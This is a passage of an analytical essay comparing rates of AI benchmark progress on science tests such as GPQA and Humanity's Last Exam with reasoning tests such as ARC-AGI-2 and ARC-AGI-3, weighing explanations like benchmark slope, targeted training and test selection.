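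Harnesses can matter as much on science tests as on ARC. On FrontierScience Research, Wizwand lists Argus, a system built on a 35-billion-parameter model, at 13.2% with a single agent and 25.0% with several agents in parallel. The higher score matches GPT-5.2's. A comparison that fixed the harness for ARC but not for the science tests would therefore understate progress on ARC relative to science.

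**Other science tests.** Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in about 1.2 years. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a similar rise, from scores often below 10% in early 2025 to more than 40% by June 2026. With a floor of 4.8%, the log-odds rose by about 1.65 a year, which implies a 10-90 time of 2.7 years. Including Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0% would shorten this to 2.4 years, but Fable 5.1 used tools.

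The gap may be smaller over a range that scores on both tests have covered. On Humanity's Last Exam, rescaled scores of 10% and 40% correspond to raw scores of 14.3% and 42.9%. The frontier score rose from just below 14.3% to just above 42.9% in at most 15 months. On ARC-AGI-2, the frontier score crossed the same rescaled range in at most 10 months. Both times are upper limits, so they don't show which rise was faster. Most of the evidence for a large gap therefore comes from the upper half of the scale, which scores on Humanity's Last Exam have only recently entered.

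Scores on FrontierScience Research have barely risen. The rise from 25% to 33.4% by May 2026 gives 0.53 log-odds a year, or a 10-90 time of about eight years. But on the 60 public questions, a rise of 8.4 points is well within the noise. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.4 a year, which is about the same as GPQA's rate and much slower than ARC-AGI-2's. The date is also doubtful, because Wizwand also gives May 2026 for GPT-5.2, which was released five months earlier. The top score may now be higher than 33.4%, since OpenAI's launch table for Astra omits the test.

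Leaving out unfinished tests would reduce science to GPQA alone and reasoning to the first two versions of ARC. Including them with the Kaplan–Meier method still gives reasoning the shorter median time, under two years. The median for science is GPQA's time, at least 2.7 years, because no other science test has finished. Each estimate depends on only one or two completed rises.

### Slope could remove the gap

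ARC-AGI-2 scores may have risen faster only because the benchmark's slope is higher. Expressing each benchmark's rise in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows how large a difference the slope would have to explain.

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by about 24 points and GPQA's corrected log-odds rose by 2.9. At that ratio, going from 10% to 90% on GPQA takes about 37 ECI points. The frontier has recently gained 14 ECI points a year, so the 0.7 years on ARC-AGI-2 correspond to about 10 points. The two mathematics tests compared earlier, Mock AIME and GSM8K, span 21 and 28 ECI points respectively.

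If general capability explains everything, GPQA covers a range of ability 3.7 times as wide as ARC-AGI-2 does. The remaining factor of 1.3 in the 4.8 comes from timing, because the frontier's ECI rose more slowly in GPQA's early years. On this account, models have improved at science and reasoning at the same rate.

The calculation can't show that this explanation is right, because it derives ARC-AGI-2's range from the speed of the rise it is meant to explain. Another explanation fits equally well, in which the two tests have similar slopes and reasoning ability is improving several times as fast. Distinguishing between them requires ARC-AGI-2 scores for many models with known ECI values. If scores among weak and strong models released in the same month also go from 10% to 90% within about 10 ECI points, the benchmark is that steep. If that increase takes 30 ECI points, something other than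 general capability drove the rapid rise.

### Other explanations for the gap

Differences in calendar period explain only a small part of the gap between GPQA and ARC-AGI-2. Much of GPQA's rise happened before reasoning models, which brought faster progress on most tests. GPQA's corrected log-odds rose by 0.85 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and by 1.5 a year from GPT-4o to Astra. Even at the later rate, its 10-90 time is 2.9 years, three times the 0.95 years for ARC-AGI-2 over its longer series.

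Developers may have put more effort into training for ARC than for GPQA. ARC offers a public prize and large numbers of practice puzzles, and Gemini 3 appears to have been trained on ARC data. According to Jedlička, the competition showed that synthetic data and methods that adapt a system during the test are becoming more important. Synthetic data is easier to make for ARC because a program can generate new grid puzzles, while a new graduate-level chemistry question usually needs a chemist to write it.

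The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 are only weak evidence for this explanation, because new tests are designed to be hard for current models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, as one might expect if training had taught it to solve grid puzzles rather than to reason. But models also do worse on newer science tests. Astra scored 96% on GPQA and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, even with tools. Science gets targeted effort too, since OpenAI expects progress there to come partly from work aimed at scientific skills.

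Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers. This can't explain why ARC-AGI-2 scores rose faster than GPQA scores, because a program can check a letter from A to D at least as easily as a coloured grid. It may help explain the slow progress on FrontierScience Research, where answers are harder to mark. Wang and colleagues also expect noise in the marking to lower the highest achievable score on this part, which would make models seem further from that limit than they are.

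Differences in difficulty spread and scoring probably explain more of the gap in slope between GPQA and ARC-AGI-2 than timing does, though nobody has measured how much. GPQA mixes questions that GPT-4 could answer with questions that the best models still get wrong. ARC-AGI-2 excludes tasks that brute-force programs could solve and includes only tasks that at least two people had solved, which narrows the range of difficulty from both ends. ARC's all-or-nothing scoring also tends to shorten the rise in scores. These features make a high slope for ARC-AGI-2 plausible.

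Akhtar and colleagues caution that a benchmark's age can distort comparisons between kinds of test, because older tests are more often saturated and some kinds of test are older than others. That caution applies here, since GPQA dates from 2023 and ARC-AGI-2 from 2025. Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks curated by experts are less prone to saturation. Specialists wrote all three science tests, so the slower progress on them could be due to careful question writing rather than the subject matter.

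### What six tests can establish about two categories

The scores firmly support the narrow claim that general-purpose models went from 10% to 90% at least twice as fast on ARC-AGI-2 as on GPQA. Extending this to science and reasoning in general requires assuming that other tests in each category behave similarly. OpenAI's launch table provides a check on that assumption because it lists scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and its direct successor, GPT-6 Astra, on several tests of both kinds. The calendar period and the general improvement in the models are therefore the same in every row.

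| Test | Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | Science | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.02 |
| MedChemBench | Science | 47.4% | 49.3% | 0.08 |
| GeneBench Pro | Science | 32.3% | 37.1% | 0.21 |
| GPQA Diamond (corrected for guessing) | Science | 94.6% | 96.0% | 0.32 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.84 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Reasoning | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.43 |
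| ARC-AGI-1 | Reasoning | 97.5% | 98.5% | 0.52 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (Standard harness) | Reasoning | 7.8% | 62.7% | 2.99 |

Whether science or reasoning appears to have improved faster can depend on the choice of tests, because the gains differ far more within each category than between typical tests of the two. On LifeSciBench and ARC-AGI-3, reasoning appears to have improved more than 100 times as fast as science. On Terminal-Bench Science and ARC-AGI-2, science appears to have improved four times as fast as reasoning. The table can't give a reliable average for either category, because the gains on GPQA and the first two ARC versions are small enough to be noise and OpenAI chose which tests to publish.

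Six tests give only weak evidence that category affects the speed of progress. If category made no difference and the six tests were independent, the three reasoning tests would still be the fastest three by chance one time in 20. But the ARC versions have the same designers and use similar ideas, so it is safer to count them as one family alongside the three science tests. That family would be the fastest of the four by chance one time in four.

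A convincing comparison would need many more tests, written by different authors and run on the same models. If 10-90 times within each category typically differ from the category's average by a factor of 2.5, detecting a true twofold difference between the categories four times out of five would take about 27 independent tests of each kind. The total, about 54, is close to the 60 benchmarks of all kinds that Akhtar and colleagues studied, and each test would need a full history of scores.
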